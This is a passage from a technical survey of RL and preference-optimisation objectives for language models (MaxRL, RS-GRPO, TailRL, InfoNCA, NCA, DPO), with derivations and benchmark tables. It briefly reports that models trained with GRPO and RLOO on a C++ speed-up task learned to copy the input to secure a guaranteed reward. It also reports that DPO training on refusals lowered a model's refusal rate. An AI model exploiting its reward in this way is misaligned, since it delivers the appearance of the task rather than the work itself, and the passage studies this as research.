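and S follows a binomial distribution. The slope h′(p) is the average difference in credit between a right and a wrong answer, and it acts as the weight on a prompt with success probability p.

The formula also covers self-normalised weights at any temperature, with Z_i = K w_i. When K = 2 and the other response is wrong, a correct response has weight a/(a + 1), where a = exp(1/β), and a wrong one has weight 1/2. If the other response is correct, the weights are 1/2 and 1/(a + 1). The difference is (a − 1)/(2(a + 1)) in both cases, so the slope does not depend on p. With two samples and pass-or-fail rewards, the temperature therefore changes only the size of the update, and the preference for risk disappears.

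Larger groups gradually restore the extra weight on harder problems. At β = 0.25, a problem that the model solves 10 per cent of the time should have 7.7 times the weight of one that it solves 90 per cent of the time. The actual ratio is 1 for K = 2, 2.3 for K = 4 and 6.1 for K = 16.

Davis and Recht show that the basic policy gradient optimises p, averaging over successes optimises a function close to log p, and GRPO optimises approximately 2 arcsin √p because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The table gives the resulting weights h′(p). Only ratios within a column matter, since the learning rate can rescale a whole column.

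| Success probability | Mean reward | Risk-seeking, β = 0.5, large K | GRPO, large K | Average over successes, K = 16 | log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 3.0 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.76 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.47 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

GRPO gives as much weight to a problem solved 90 per cent of the time as to one solved 10 per cent of the time. Tajwar and colleagues conjecture that this contributes to the loss of variety that often follows GRPO training. Sampling limits the weight from averaging over successes to at most K, however rare success is, as the column for K = 16 shows.

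The case for preferring log p is less clear. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any function to p itself. All increasing functions of p have the same optimum on a single question, and also on many questions if the model can answer them all perfectly. They add that log p is a likelihood in the usual sense only when a question has a single correct response. Sun and colleagues also object that the classical results in favour of maximum likelihood assume the data come from a fixed population, whereas here they come from the model being trained.

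Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, treats the choice as a dial. The weight on a prompt is p^(−γ), which gives mean reward at γ = 0, log p at γ = 1 and an even stronger emphasis on hard prompts above that. As with log p, a finite group cuts the corresponding series off after K terms, and Zheng derives an exactly unbiased estimator for what remains. It multiplies the average over the s successes by a factor that depends on s. For K = 16, the factors are:

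| Successes in the group | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 1 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At γ = 1, a single lucky success moves the model as far as an average over 16 would, although it is a much noisier signal. When γ is above 1, the noisiest groups cause the largest updates. Zheng compares the objectives at equal update length and shows that the best γ depends on the metric, on how easily each prompt's success rate moves and on the noise. In a stylised example, the best γ is below 1. These results come from derivations and don't establish which γ works best in a real training run.

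### Results on mazes and mathematics

Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL in a setting where log p can be computed exactly. An image classifier, ResNet-50, sampled a class for each ImageNet picture and received a reward of 1 if the class was correct. With enough samples per picture, MaxRL closely matched ordinary cross-entropy training, which maximises log p directly. The basic policy gradient made almost no progress from its low initial success rate.

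They then trained a transformer with about 3 million parameters to solve mazes, using a million different training mazes and between 4 and 128 samples per maze. At every pass@k they measured, RLOO with 128 samples did worse than MaxRL with 4, and GRPO with 128 did worse than MaxRL with 16.

On GSM8K, a small dataset of school mathematics problems, a model with 360 million parameters reached its best pass@1 after about 10 epochs of training with GRPO or RLOO. MaxRL was slower at first, but it overtook them at about 30 epochs and was still improving at 50. It was also the only method that consistently beat the starting model's pass@k.

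The largest experiments used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems with K = 16. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO's pass@1, and it improved pass@k over both GRPO and the starting model in seven of eight comparisons. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, the MaxRL models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples to match GRPO.

Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same models and training problems with K = 8. Their method, CurveRL, weights a prompt by how its success rate ranks among those of recent prompts and by how many prompts have similar rates. The scores are percentages averaged over five benchmarks.

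| Method | 1.7B, pass@1 | 1.7B, pass@64 | 4B, pass@1 | 4B, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.5 | 33.8 | 16.5 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 16.1 | 32.6 | 25.1 | 43.7 |
| MaxRL | 16.9 | 37.7 | 26.4 | 48.7 |
| CurveRL | 17.1 | 39.9 | 26.7 | 53.4 |

MaxRL's advantage over GRPO is reproducible, at about one point on pass@1 and five on pass@64. CurveRL's further gain suggests that 1/p is not the only effective weight.

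Jiang and colleagues compared RS-GRPO with a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, so their baseline optimises mean reward. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model and training set | Mean reward: pass@1 / pass@32 | Risk-seeking: pass@1 / pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepMath | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepMath | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
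| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 24.5 / 40.0 | 26.4 / 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 23.7 / 41.8 | 24.8 / 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

Pass@32 rose in every row and pass@1 in all but one. Two methods that directly optimise pass@k reached an even higher pass@32 on the 7B model with DeepMath, 51.0 and 49.8, but their pass@1 was slightly below the baseline's. Jiang and colleagues also tried temperatures of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and recommend 0.5 as a compromise. At lower temperatures, the model solved more of the training problems at least once, but its average training reward rose more slowly.

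### Rewards between 0 and 1

The series for log p requires a reward that is either 0 or 1. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extend it by turning a graded reward into many pass-or-fail tests. For rewards between 0 and 1, let p(τ) be the probability that a response scores above a threshold τ. The mean reward is the integral of p(τ) over all thresholds, and their method, TailRL, maximises the integral of log p(τ) instead. The gradient is again a series, with the expected best reward among k samples in place of pass@k:

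∇ ∫₀¹ log p(τ) dτ = Σ_{k≥1} (1/k) ∇E[ max(r_1, …, r_k) ]

A group of K samples gives an unbiased gradient of the first K terms. The responses that exceed a threshold share one unit of credit equally, and each response's weight is its total credit over all thresholds. For the four programs with rewards of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, the first two share the credit for thresholds below 0.5, so each gets 0.25. Only the first exceeds the thresholds between 0.5 and 1, so it gets another 0.5. The weights are therefore 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0.

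The method has no temperature. The weights in a group sum to the group's highest reward instead of to one, so a group in which every response scores zero has no influence. Exponential weights also work with graded rewards, but how strongly they favour the best response depends on β.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues found the largest gains from TailRL where good responses were rare or where a mediocre response was safe. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite C++ programs to run faster. The reward was the speed-up, or zero if the program failed any test. Before training, 74.4 per cent of rewrites were wrong, 23.5 per cent were correct but no faster, and 2.1 per cent were correct and faster. Models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the input, which guarantees a reward of 1. More than 98 per cent of their programs were correct, but even the best of 1,024 attempts was no faster than the original.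 With TailRL, the mean reward reached 2.92 during training, and the best of 1,024 attempts ran 7.7 times as fast as the original on average. A single TailRL attempt was less likely to be correct than one from GRPO or RLOO, which matters if nobody tests the program before using it.

TailRL and RLOO had similar pass@1 on a task of clicking the right element in a screenshot, but TailRL needed only 8 samples with a 3B model, and 4 with a 7B model, to match RLOO's pass@1024. In a maze task with partial credit, TailRL learned from starting models that found a shortest path in only 0.01 per cent of attempts, while GRPO and RLOO did not learn reliably from these models. The differences narrowed when the starting model succeeded more often.

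### The price of emphasising hard prompts

Emphasis on hard prompts can lower average accuracy when prompts compete for the same parameters. Consider again a model too small to tell its prompts apart, which writes a loop with the same probability every time. Suppose that three quarters of the prompts require a loop and the rest require recursion, with a reward of 1 for the right choice and 0 otherwise. Maximising the series cut off after K terms gives the following results:

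| K | Probability of a loop | pass@1 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1.00 | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.89 | 69% | 84% |
| Very large | 0.75 | 62.5% | 92% |

Sampling more responses per prompt makes this model less likely to answer correctly on the first attempt but more likely to do so within four attempts. The group size sets this trade-off, even if the engineer increased it only to reduce noise.

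*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) traces falls in pass@1 under pass@k training to this kind of conflict. Improving performance on some prompts worsens it on others, and the reweighting can give more weight to the prompts that cause this. In the mathematics experiments above, pass@1 mostly held or rose, so the conflict was apparently mild there. It was still visible in Jiang and colleagues' comparison with GRPO. About 8 per cent of problems moved from no correct answers to an accuracy of up to 40 per cent, while 3 per cent moved the other way. Another 3 per cent dropped from perfect accuracy to between 60 and 100 per cent, while 1 per cent did the reverse.

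Averaging over successes also amplifies the noise from hard prompts. For a problem that the model solves 1 per cent of the time, with K = 16, the expected update and its noise are both about 15 times as large as under the policy gradient on mean reward. The prompt's signal-to-noise ratio does not improve, but its noise makes up more of the batch's total.

At a success rate of 1 per cent, 85 per cent of groups of 16 contain no correct response, which is why the weight in the earlier table is 14.9 and not 100. Davis and Recht describe how to follow the gradient of log p exactly by sampling until a fixed number of correct responses appear. At a success rate of one in a thousand, however, each correct response takes a thousand attempts on average, and the sampling never ends if the model never succeeds.

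Emphasising rare successes can help indirectly by keeping them from becoming rarer. In Tajwar and colleagues' runs, MaxRL produced at least one correct response to a larger share of the training problems than GRPO, and the gap persisted as training continued. But RS-GRPO did not beat the starting model at high k for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, although it did better than GRPO. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the best policy was too far from where these models began.

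## Noise-contrastive alignment with scalar rewards

A weighted log-likelihood gives every sampled response a positive coefficient, even the worst one in the group. Chen and colleagues turn the same self-normalised weights into labels for a classification problem, which also pushes down the likelihood of poor responses. They derive two losses: InfoNCA, which compares the responses in a group with one another, and NCA, which evaluates each response separately.

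### Learning a distribution by telling it from noise

Noise-contrastive estimation, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen proposed in 2010, fits a distribution whose normaliser is too expensive to compute. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) sums up the idea as "learning by comparison". Take samples from the data distribution p, mix in an equal number from a known noise distribution q, and train a classifier to tell them apart. By Bayes' rule, the best possible classifier gives a sample y the probability

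p(y) / ( p(y) + q(y) ) = σ( log( p(y)/q(y) ) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

of being data. A classifier that outputs σ(s(y)) therefore learns the score s = log(p/q), and anyone who knows q can read off p. The normaliser needs no sum over all outcomes, because it becomes one more parameter that the classifier has to get right. The gradients are also well behaved. *A Family of Computationally Efficient and Simple Estimators for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2012) points out that the factor multiplying each gradient term is always below one, whereas the density ratio in importance sampling has no upper limit.

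A multi-class version called InfoNCE trains the classifier to identify one data sample among several noise samples. For a language model, the reward-tilted target π_β is the data distribution and π_0 is the noise distribution. Sampling from π_β is still hard, but training doesn't require it because the reward determines the classifier's correct output.

### Which response came from the target?

Suppose that a group contains one response from π_β, in a random position, and K − 1 responses from π_0. If the target's response is in position i, the probability of the whole group is

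π_β(y_i|x) Π_{j≠i} π_0(y_j|x) = ( π_β(y_i|x) / π_0(y_i|x) ) Π_j π_0(y_j|x)

The product on the right is the same for every i. Every position is equally likely in advance, so Bayes' rule leaves only the ratios, which are exp(r_i/β)/Z(x). Z(x) cancels, and the probability that response i is the one from the target is

exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β) = w_i

Each self-normalised weight is therefore also the probability that its sample came from the target, given that one of the samples did. For the four programs with rewards of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, at β = 1, the probability that the first is the one from the target is 43 per cent.

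The model makes its own guess in the same way. Give each response the score

s_i = λ log( π_θ(y_i|x) / π_0(y_i|x) )

and let q_i = exp(s_i)/Σ_j exp(s_j). Training minimises the average of −log q_i for the true position. Importance sampling converts this into an average over groups that come entirely from π_0, in which the term for response i has the weight exp(r_i/β)/(K Z(x)). Chen and colleagues then replace Z(x) with the group's average of exp(r/β), and the weight becomes w_i:

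L_InfoNCA = −Σ_i w_i log q_i

This is a listwise loss, a cross-entropy between the softmax of the rewards and the softmax of the model's scores.

Replacing Z(x) does less harm here than in a weighted log-likelihood. The cross-entropy in a group is smallest when q_i = w_i for every response, and the scores s = r/β + C(x) achieve this in every possible group, for any constant C(x). The replacement changes only how much weight each group gets. In the problem that the model solves one time in ten, with β = 0.25 and K = 4, the exact loss would give a group with one success 14.4 times the weight of a group of four failures. InfoNCA weights them equally, but with λ = 1 a sufficiently flexible model still reaches the target's success rate of 0.86. A weighted log-likelihood on the same groups of four would reach only 0.33.

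The proofs set λ to 1, but the default in Chen and colleagues' experiments is 0.01. Solving λ log(π_θ/π_0) = r/β + C(x) gives a policy proportional to π_0 exp(r/(λβ)). InfoNCA's target distribution therefore has temperature λβ, which is 0.0001 when β is also 0.01. A perfect fit would put almost all the probability on the best response, but in practice training stops long before that point.

### DPO as a limiting case

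With two responses and different rewards, letting β go to zero moves all the weight to the better one. Calling it y_w and the other y_l, InfoNCA becomes

−log( exp(s_w) / ( exp(s_w) + exp(s_l) ) ) = −log σ( s_w − s_l )

which is the DPO loss of Rafailov and colleagues. Their derivation assumed the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one response depends on the difference in reward. Chen and colleagues reach the same formula without a model of human preferences.

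At K = 2 and a higher temperature, the label is σ((r_1 − r_2)/β) for the first response and one minus that for the second, and InfoNCA is DPO with soft labels. With a soft label, the loss on a single pair is lowest at a finite gap between the scores, so training stops widening the gap there, whereas with a hard label the loss keeps falling however large the gap becomes.

### Target or sampling policy?

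NCA puts the question about one response at a time. If the response is equally likely to come from π_β or π_0, the probability that it came from π_β is

π_β(y|x) / ( π_0(y|x) + π_β(y|x) ) = σ( r(x,y)/β − log Z(x) )

Now Z(x) does not cancel. With Z(x) estimated at 1.59, this probability is 0.63 for the first of the four programs, 0.51 for the second, and 0.39 for each of the other two.

The model's guess is σ(s). The classification loss averages −log σ(s) over the target's responses and −log σ(−s) over π_0's. Importance sampling turns the first average into one over π_0 as well, with weight exp(r/β)/Z(x), and the group average again stands in for Z(x):

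L_NCA = −Σ_i [ w_i log σ(s_i) + (1/K) log σ(−s_i) ]

The first term raises each score in proportion to its self-normalised weight, and the second lowers every score with the same weight, 1/K. For a single group, the two terms balance at s_i = log(K w_i), which is 0.54, 0.04, −0.46 and −0.46 for the four programs. The best response in a group always has a weight of at least 1/K, so its balance point is never below zero.

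In NCA, the substitution for Z(x) does change the optimum. Averaged over fresh groups from π_0, the terms balance when exp(s) equals K times a response's expected weight. With λ = 1, the resulting policy is the distribution of soft best-of-N sampling, the draw from a finite group that Phan and colleagues analysed. NCA therefore has the full bias of this sampling, and on the one-in-ten problem with K = 4 it converges to a success rate of 0.33.

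Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, found a related difference between the two kinds of loss. The ranking version recovers the true distribution with any number of noise samples, even if the normaliser varies between inputs, whereas the yes-or-no version requires scores that are already normalised for every input. A language model's probabilities always sum to one, so at λ = 1 it meets this condition if it can represent the target. At λ = 0.01 it generally cannot, because the scores NCA requires would imply probabilities that sum to more than one, and training can only approximate them.

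### The first update

Differentiating the losses gives the coefficient with which each response's gradient, λ∇log π_θ(y_i|x), enters the update:

InfoNCA: w_i − q_i

NCA: w_i σ(−s_i) − (1/K) σ(s_i)

At the start, π_θ equals π_0 and every score is zero, so q_i is 1/K and both sigmoids are one half. The coefficients are then w_i − 1/K for InfoNCA and half that for NCA, so the two losses initially move the model in the same direction. The table gives the coefficients for the four programs at β = 1, first at the start and then after all four scores have fallen by 1.

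| Response | InfoNCA, start | NCA, start | InfoNCA, all scores at −1 | NCA, all scores at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.177 | 0.088 | 0.177 | 0.245 |
| Second | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.122 |
| Third | −0.093 | −0.046 | −0.093 | 0.048 |
| Fourth | −0.093 | −0.046 | −0.093 | 0.048 |

InfoNCA's coefficients always sum to zero, and they do not change when every score in a group falls by the same amount, because the loss depends only on the differences between scores. With λ = 0.1, a score of −1 means that a response is about 22,000 times less probable than under π_0. When all four responses have this score, NCA pushes all their probabilities up, with the strongest push on the best one.

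### How the best response becomes less likely

During DPO training, the preferred response often loses probability along with the rejected one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*. It can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that driving the rejected response's probability to zero is enough to minimise the loss, whatever happens to the preferred one.

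If training covered every response that π_0 could generate, the requirement that probabilities sum to one would fix the missing constant C(x) at −log Z(x) when λ = 1. A dataset with two or four responses per prompt covers almost none of them, so the probability that its responses lose can shift to responses that the loss doesn't include. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) attributes the problem to DPO's use of an oversimplified regulariser. The complete regulariser also constrains the unobserved responses, but it requires a sum over all of them, so the method has to approximate it.

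A positive coefficient on the preferred response does not prevent the fall, because responses share parameters. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-likelihoods. A small DPO step changes the log-likelihood of the preferred response by a positive number times

‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

If the responses are similar enough, the inner product exceeds the squared length and the preferred response loses probability. Razin and colleagues derive a measure of the same form for each training pair, using the network's internal representations of the two responses instead of gradients. Unlike other similarity measures, this measure identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement.

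In their simplest experiments, they trained a model on a single prompt with one-token answers. When "Yes" was preferred to "No", Llama-3-8B's probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but this was harmless because variants such as "yes" replaced it. When "No" was preferred to "Never", OLMo-1B's probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more likely. This can happen because the update follows the difference between the two tokens' vectors. Subtracting one from the other removes what "No" and "Never" have in common, and the remainder can point towards the opposite answer.

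The same thing happened with longer responses. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using refusals as the preferred responses, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Removing the pairs whose two responses were most similar prevented this drop. It worked better than adding a supervised fine-tuning term for the preferred responses, so keeping their likelihood high does not fully solve the problem.

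*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of this fall in likelihood to a few outlier tokens whose probability collapses. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that likelihoods also fall on test data, so the effect is not just a by-product of memorising the training pairs.

NCA does not prevent the first drop, because its first step has the same direction as DPO's. It responds afterwards. For a pair with a hard label, the loss is

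−log σ(s_w) − ½ log σ(−s_w) − ½ log σ(−s_l)

and the coefficient on the preferred response is ¼ at the start. As s_w falls it rises towards 1, while the downward push on the rejected response fades. DPO's two coefficients always have the same size.

How soon the correction arrives depends on λ. If the preferred response's log-likelihood has dropped by 10, the coefficient is 0.60 at λ = 0.1 but only 0.29 at λ = 0.01. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows how to select pairwise NCA in the widely used training library TRL, and sets λ to 0.01 because, it says, a small value makes the absolute term dominate. The gradient implies the reverse, since a small λ keeps the scores near zero, where NCA's gradient is half of DPO's.

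### Results on general instructions

In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested both losses on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 instructions, each with four responses that GPT-4 had rated from 0 to 10. They started from a fine-tuned Mistral-7B and trained for one epoch. The DPO baseline pairs the best response with one of the other three at random. Two further baselines use all four responses. One pairs the best with each of the others, and the second uses all six possible pairs. IPO is another pairwise loss, and KTO learns from single responses labelled good or bad. AlpacaEval is the percentage of answers that a GPT-4 judge prefers to a reference model's. The last column is the share of comparisons against the DPO model that each method won in a human preference study.

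| Method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Wins against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.45 | 85.2 | – |
| KTO | 7.12 | 91.9 | – |
| IPO | 7.45 | 90.6 | – |
| DPO | 7.34 | 90.6 | 50.0% |
| DPO, three pairs per prompt | 7.22 | 91.6 | 58.1% |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.3 | 48.1% |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.4 | 56.9% |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.3 | 59.4% |

InfoNCA has the highest score on both automatic benchmarks, but the human judges did not clearly distinguish it from three-pair DPO. All the win rates are multiples of 1/160, which is consistent with one judgement for each turn of MT-Bench's 80 two-turn conversations. With 160 judgements, the standard error would be about four percentage points, which is larger than the gap between 56.9 and 59.4 per cent, a difference of four judgements.

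The advantage over DPO appears to come from the number of responses. Chen and colleagues kept the best response to each prompt and varied how many others they added:

| | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCA, MT-Bench | 7.38 | 7.59 | 7.63 |
| InfoNCA, AlpacaEval | 90.7 | 90.2 | 92.4 |
| NCA, MT-Bench | 7.32 | 7.33 | 7.52 |
| NCA, AlpacaEval | 89.9 | 90.3 | 90.3 |

With two responses, InfoNCA performs as well as DPO, as the derivation predicts. The size of the rewards probably had little effect. If the ratings enter the softmax on their original scale, a half-point lead at β = 0.01 gives the best response e^50 times the weight of the next. The labels then identify only the best response, and the remaining difference from DPO is that InfoNCA compares this response with three others at once.

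Both losses depend on measuring likelihoods relative to π_0. When Chen and colleagues used λ log π_θ as the score instead, MT-Bench results fell to 4.65 for InfoNCA and 5.82 for NCA, below the starting model. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term brought them back to 7.15 and 6.88.

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues repeated the comparison of InfoNCA with DPO on UltraFeedback in *Multi-Preference Optimization* (2024). The table also includes their method, which contrasts the set of above-average responses with the rest. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult prompts with an automatic judge.

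| Model | Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 16.6 | 12.7 | 6.7 |
| Mistral-7B | InfoNCA | 14.8 | 9.7 | 7.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Set against set | 18.4 | 13.2 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 16.9 | 18.5 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | InfoNCA | 15.9 | 14.8 | 7.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Set against set | 18.4 | 18.4 | 7.5 |

In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, InfoNCA outperformed DPO only on MT-Bench with Mistral. DPO trained on all possible pairs again did no better than DPO trained on one pair. These results are the better test of InfoNCA because Gupta and colleagues had no stake in its success and used two base models, although they were promoting a rival method.

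They also object that InfoNCA relies on the magnitude of the rewards, so a badly calibrated reward model distorts its labels. This objection applies at moderate temperatures, where the sizes of the gaps between rewards matter. At very low temperatures, the labels depend only on which response ranks first, so a tiny and perhaps mistaken lead gives that response nearly all the label weight.

*REFA* (2024) also objects that InfoNCA can increase the probability of a response with a low rating, and demonstrates this for the version without π_0. This happens whenever the model's share q_i is below the label w_i, for example when the model has already pushed a poor program down to 5 per cent but its label is 16 per cent. A loss that aims to match a distribution has to do this. Whether it is a fault depends on whether the designer wants the tilted target or simply the best response.

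### Results on mathematics and code

Most of the evidence for NCA comes from reasoning tasks. Chen and colleagues trained on UltraInteract, a dataset of paired correct and incorrect solutions. Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024) introduced the dataset in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* and ran a similar comparison on their Eurus models. The two teams share members. In *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) later used pairwise NCA on 4,134 pairs of mathematics solutions. The table gives average benchmark scores, which are comparable only within a row because the studies used different benchmarks.

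| Study | Model | Before | DPO | KTO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 24.5 | 25.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Chen and colleagues | Mixtral-8×7B | 56.3 | 50.1 | – | 57.9 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Eurus-7B | 46.5 | 44.5 | 48.8 | 48.1 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Eurus-70B | 57.1 | failed | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.5 | – | 35.6 | 36.0 |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 45.1 | – | – | 46.0 |
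| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1 | – | – | 56.6 |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 69.8 | – | – | 70.8 |

The 11-point gain in the first row is an outlier. Two sets of short arithmetic word problems, SVAMP and ASDiv, account for 9.6 points of it. The Mistral model had also not yet been fine-tuned on UltraInteract's correct solutions, unlike the models in the next three rows. NCA raises the likelihood of the preferred solutions, so it may have taught the model what supervised fine-tuning on them would have. NCA added 1.6 to 1.9 points to the models that had already been fine-tuned this way.

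The damage from DPO is the more consistent finding. DPO lowered the average for two of the four models, and training failed on Eurus-70B because the scores fell without limit. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several other studies in which DPO hurt mathematics and reasoning. Few responses to such problems are correct, so when the preferred solution loses probability, that probability is likely to go to a wrong one. In conversation, it can more easily go to another good answer.

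Yuan and colleagues tracked the scores during training. The preferred responses' scores fell below zero under DPO but stayed positive under KTO and NCA. Ranking the three methods by the final values of these scores gives the same order as the 7B benchmark results, but three methods are too few to establish a causal link. KTO's results also show that NCA is not the only loss that can keep the preferred responses' scores positive.

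NCA's benefit was modest in Wu and colleagues' experiments. At 1.5B, SimPO, a pairwise loss without a reference model, averaged 36.6 against NCA's 36.0, a difference no larger than the variation between random seeds. Training with NCA on a smaller random subset of the pairs left three of the four models slightly worse than before. When Wu and colleagues chose pairs on which the model was confidently wrong and the loss had low curvature, NCA's average at 1.5B rose from 36.1 to 37.3 over five seeds. This gain is about twice the 0.6 points that NCA on the full data had added to the starting model.

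### Responses that other models wrote

Both derivations assume that the responses come from π_0, but in these experiments they mostly did not. Various language models wrote UltraFeedback's responses, and Yuan and colleagues drew the two responses in each UltraInteract pair from different models to increase diversity.

This mismatch does not change InfoNCA's optimum. The scores s = r/β + C(x) minimise the cross-entropy in every group, whichever model generated the responses, so the target is still a tilted version of π_0. With a weighted log-likelihood, the target would be a tilted version of the other model. NCA is more sensitive to the mismatch because the group average now estimates the normaliser under the other model instead of π_0.

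Suppose π_0 answers a yes-or-no question correctly 10 per cent of the time, and the training responses come from a stronger model that is right half the time. Let β = 0.25, λ = 1 and K be large.

| Loss | Success rate at the optimum |
|---|---|
| Reward-tilted version of π_0 (the intended target) | 86% |
| Weighted log-likelihood | 98% |
| InfoNCA | 86% |
| NCA | about 25% |

Under the stronger model, the average of exp(r/β) is 27.8 instead of 6.4. To match NCA's ideal scores, the policy would have to multiply π_0's probability of the correct answer by 1.96 and its probability of the wrong one by 0.036. The results, 20 and 3 per cent, do not add up to 100, and the best compromise gives the correct answer a probability of about 25 per cent. Good answers are common in the training data, so the classifier learns that they are weak evidence for the target.

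With long responses, the other model's texts may be ones that π_0 would almost never write. At the same settings, a reward one point higher multiplies a response's relative probability by only 55, which makes no practical difference if that probability is 10^−40. Lowering the probability of a bad text that π_0 never writes also has little effect. Most of what the model writes is outside the dataset, and the loss affects those responses only through generalisation. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) similarly points out that DPO has no mechanism to make good responses more likely if the dataset does not cover them.

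Fine-tuning on the preferred responses first, as Chen and colleagues did for Mixtral-8×7B, moves π_0 towards the data and so narrows the gap. Sampling the group from π_0 itself removes the gap but requires generating and scoring new responses.

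## Lowering the probability of poor samples within a group

Self-normalised weights are always positive, so a weighted log-likelihood pushes up the probability of even the worst response in a group. For the four programs with rewards of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, at β = 1, the two that fail both tests together receive 31 per cent of the total weight.

This matters because a group contains only a tiny fraction of the responses a language model can write. Suppose that the policy is a softmax over a table with one adjustable score for each possible response. A gradient step then changes the score of response i in proportion to w_i − π_θ(y_i|x). If the four programs are the only possible responses, each with a probability of one quarter, a failing program has a coefficient of 0.16 − 0.25 and becomes less likely. If each program instead has a probability of 10^−30, the coefficient is 0.16, and the failing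 program gains probability while the unsampled programs lose it. These changes cancel over many fresh groups, but they add noise to each update.

### Subtracting an equal share

The simplest remedy is to subtract 1/K from each weight, as RS-GRPO and MaxRL do. The coefficients w_i − 1/K then add up to zero, and a group whose responses all have the same reward no longer affects the model.

How subtracting 1/K from each weight affects noise depends on the temperature. If the gradients of the K log-likelihoods were independent, with mean zero and equal size, the variance of the update would be proportional to Σ_i w_i² without the subtraction and to Σ_i w_i² − 1/K with it. For the four programs, the subtraction would remove 84 per cent of the variance at β = 1 and 34 per cent at β = 0.25.

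At high temperatures, the zero-sum weights turn into an ordinary policy gradient. When β is large, exp(r_i/β) is close to 1 + r_i/β. Writing r̄ for the group's mean reward,

w_i ≈ (1 + r_i/β) / ( K (1 + r̄/β) ) ≈ 1/K + (r_i − r̄)/(Kβ)

and so w_i − 1/K ≈ (r_i − r̄)/(Kβ). This is the reward minus a mean baseline, up to a constant that the learning rate can absorb. The table multiplies the exact coefficients by Kβ to make them comparable with r_i − r̄.

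| Reward | r_i − r̄ | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.636 | 0.708 | 0.603 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.117 | 0.036 | −0.135 |
| 0 | −0.375 | −0.376 | −0.372 | −0.234 |
| 0 | −0.375 | −0.376 | −0.372 | −0.234 |

At β = 0.25, the program that passes one test has an above-average reward but a negative coefficient. A sample's coefficient is negative when its reward r_i is below β times the logarithm of the group's average of exp(r/β). This threshold is 0.69 at β = 0.25. It is near the group's mean reward at high temperatures and close to its best reward at very low temperatures.

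Subtracting 1/K is safe only while the samples come from the current model. The average of ∇log π_θ over π_0's responses is zero when π_θ equals π_0, but not after π_θ has moved, and the subtraction then pushes π_θ further from π_0. With a fixed set of samples, the objective Σ_i (w_i − 1/K) log π_θ(y_i|x) has no maximum, because it keeps growing as the probability of any response with a negative coefficient goes to zero.

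### The baselines of GDC++ and BRAIn

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, derived a baseline that stays valid as the model moves. Let

t_i = π_θ(y_i|x) / π_0(y_i|x)

be the factor by which response i has become more likely. The average of t ∇log π_θ over π_0 is Σ_y ∇π_θ(y|x). This is the gradient of a sum that always equals one, so it is zero for every θ. Subtracting any multiple of it leaves the average update unchanged. Korbak and colleagues chose the multiple Z(x), which for the reward-tilted target gives

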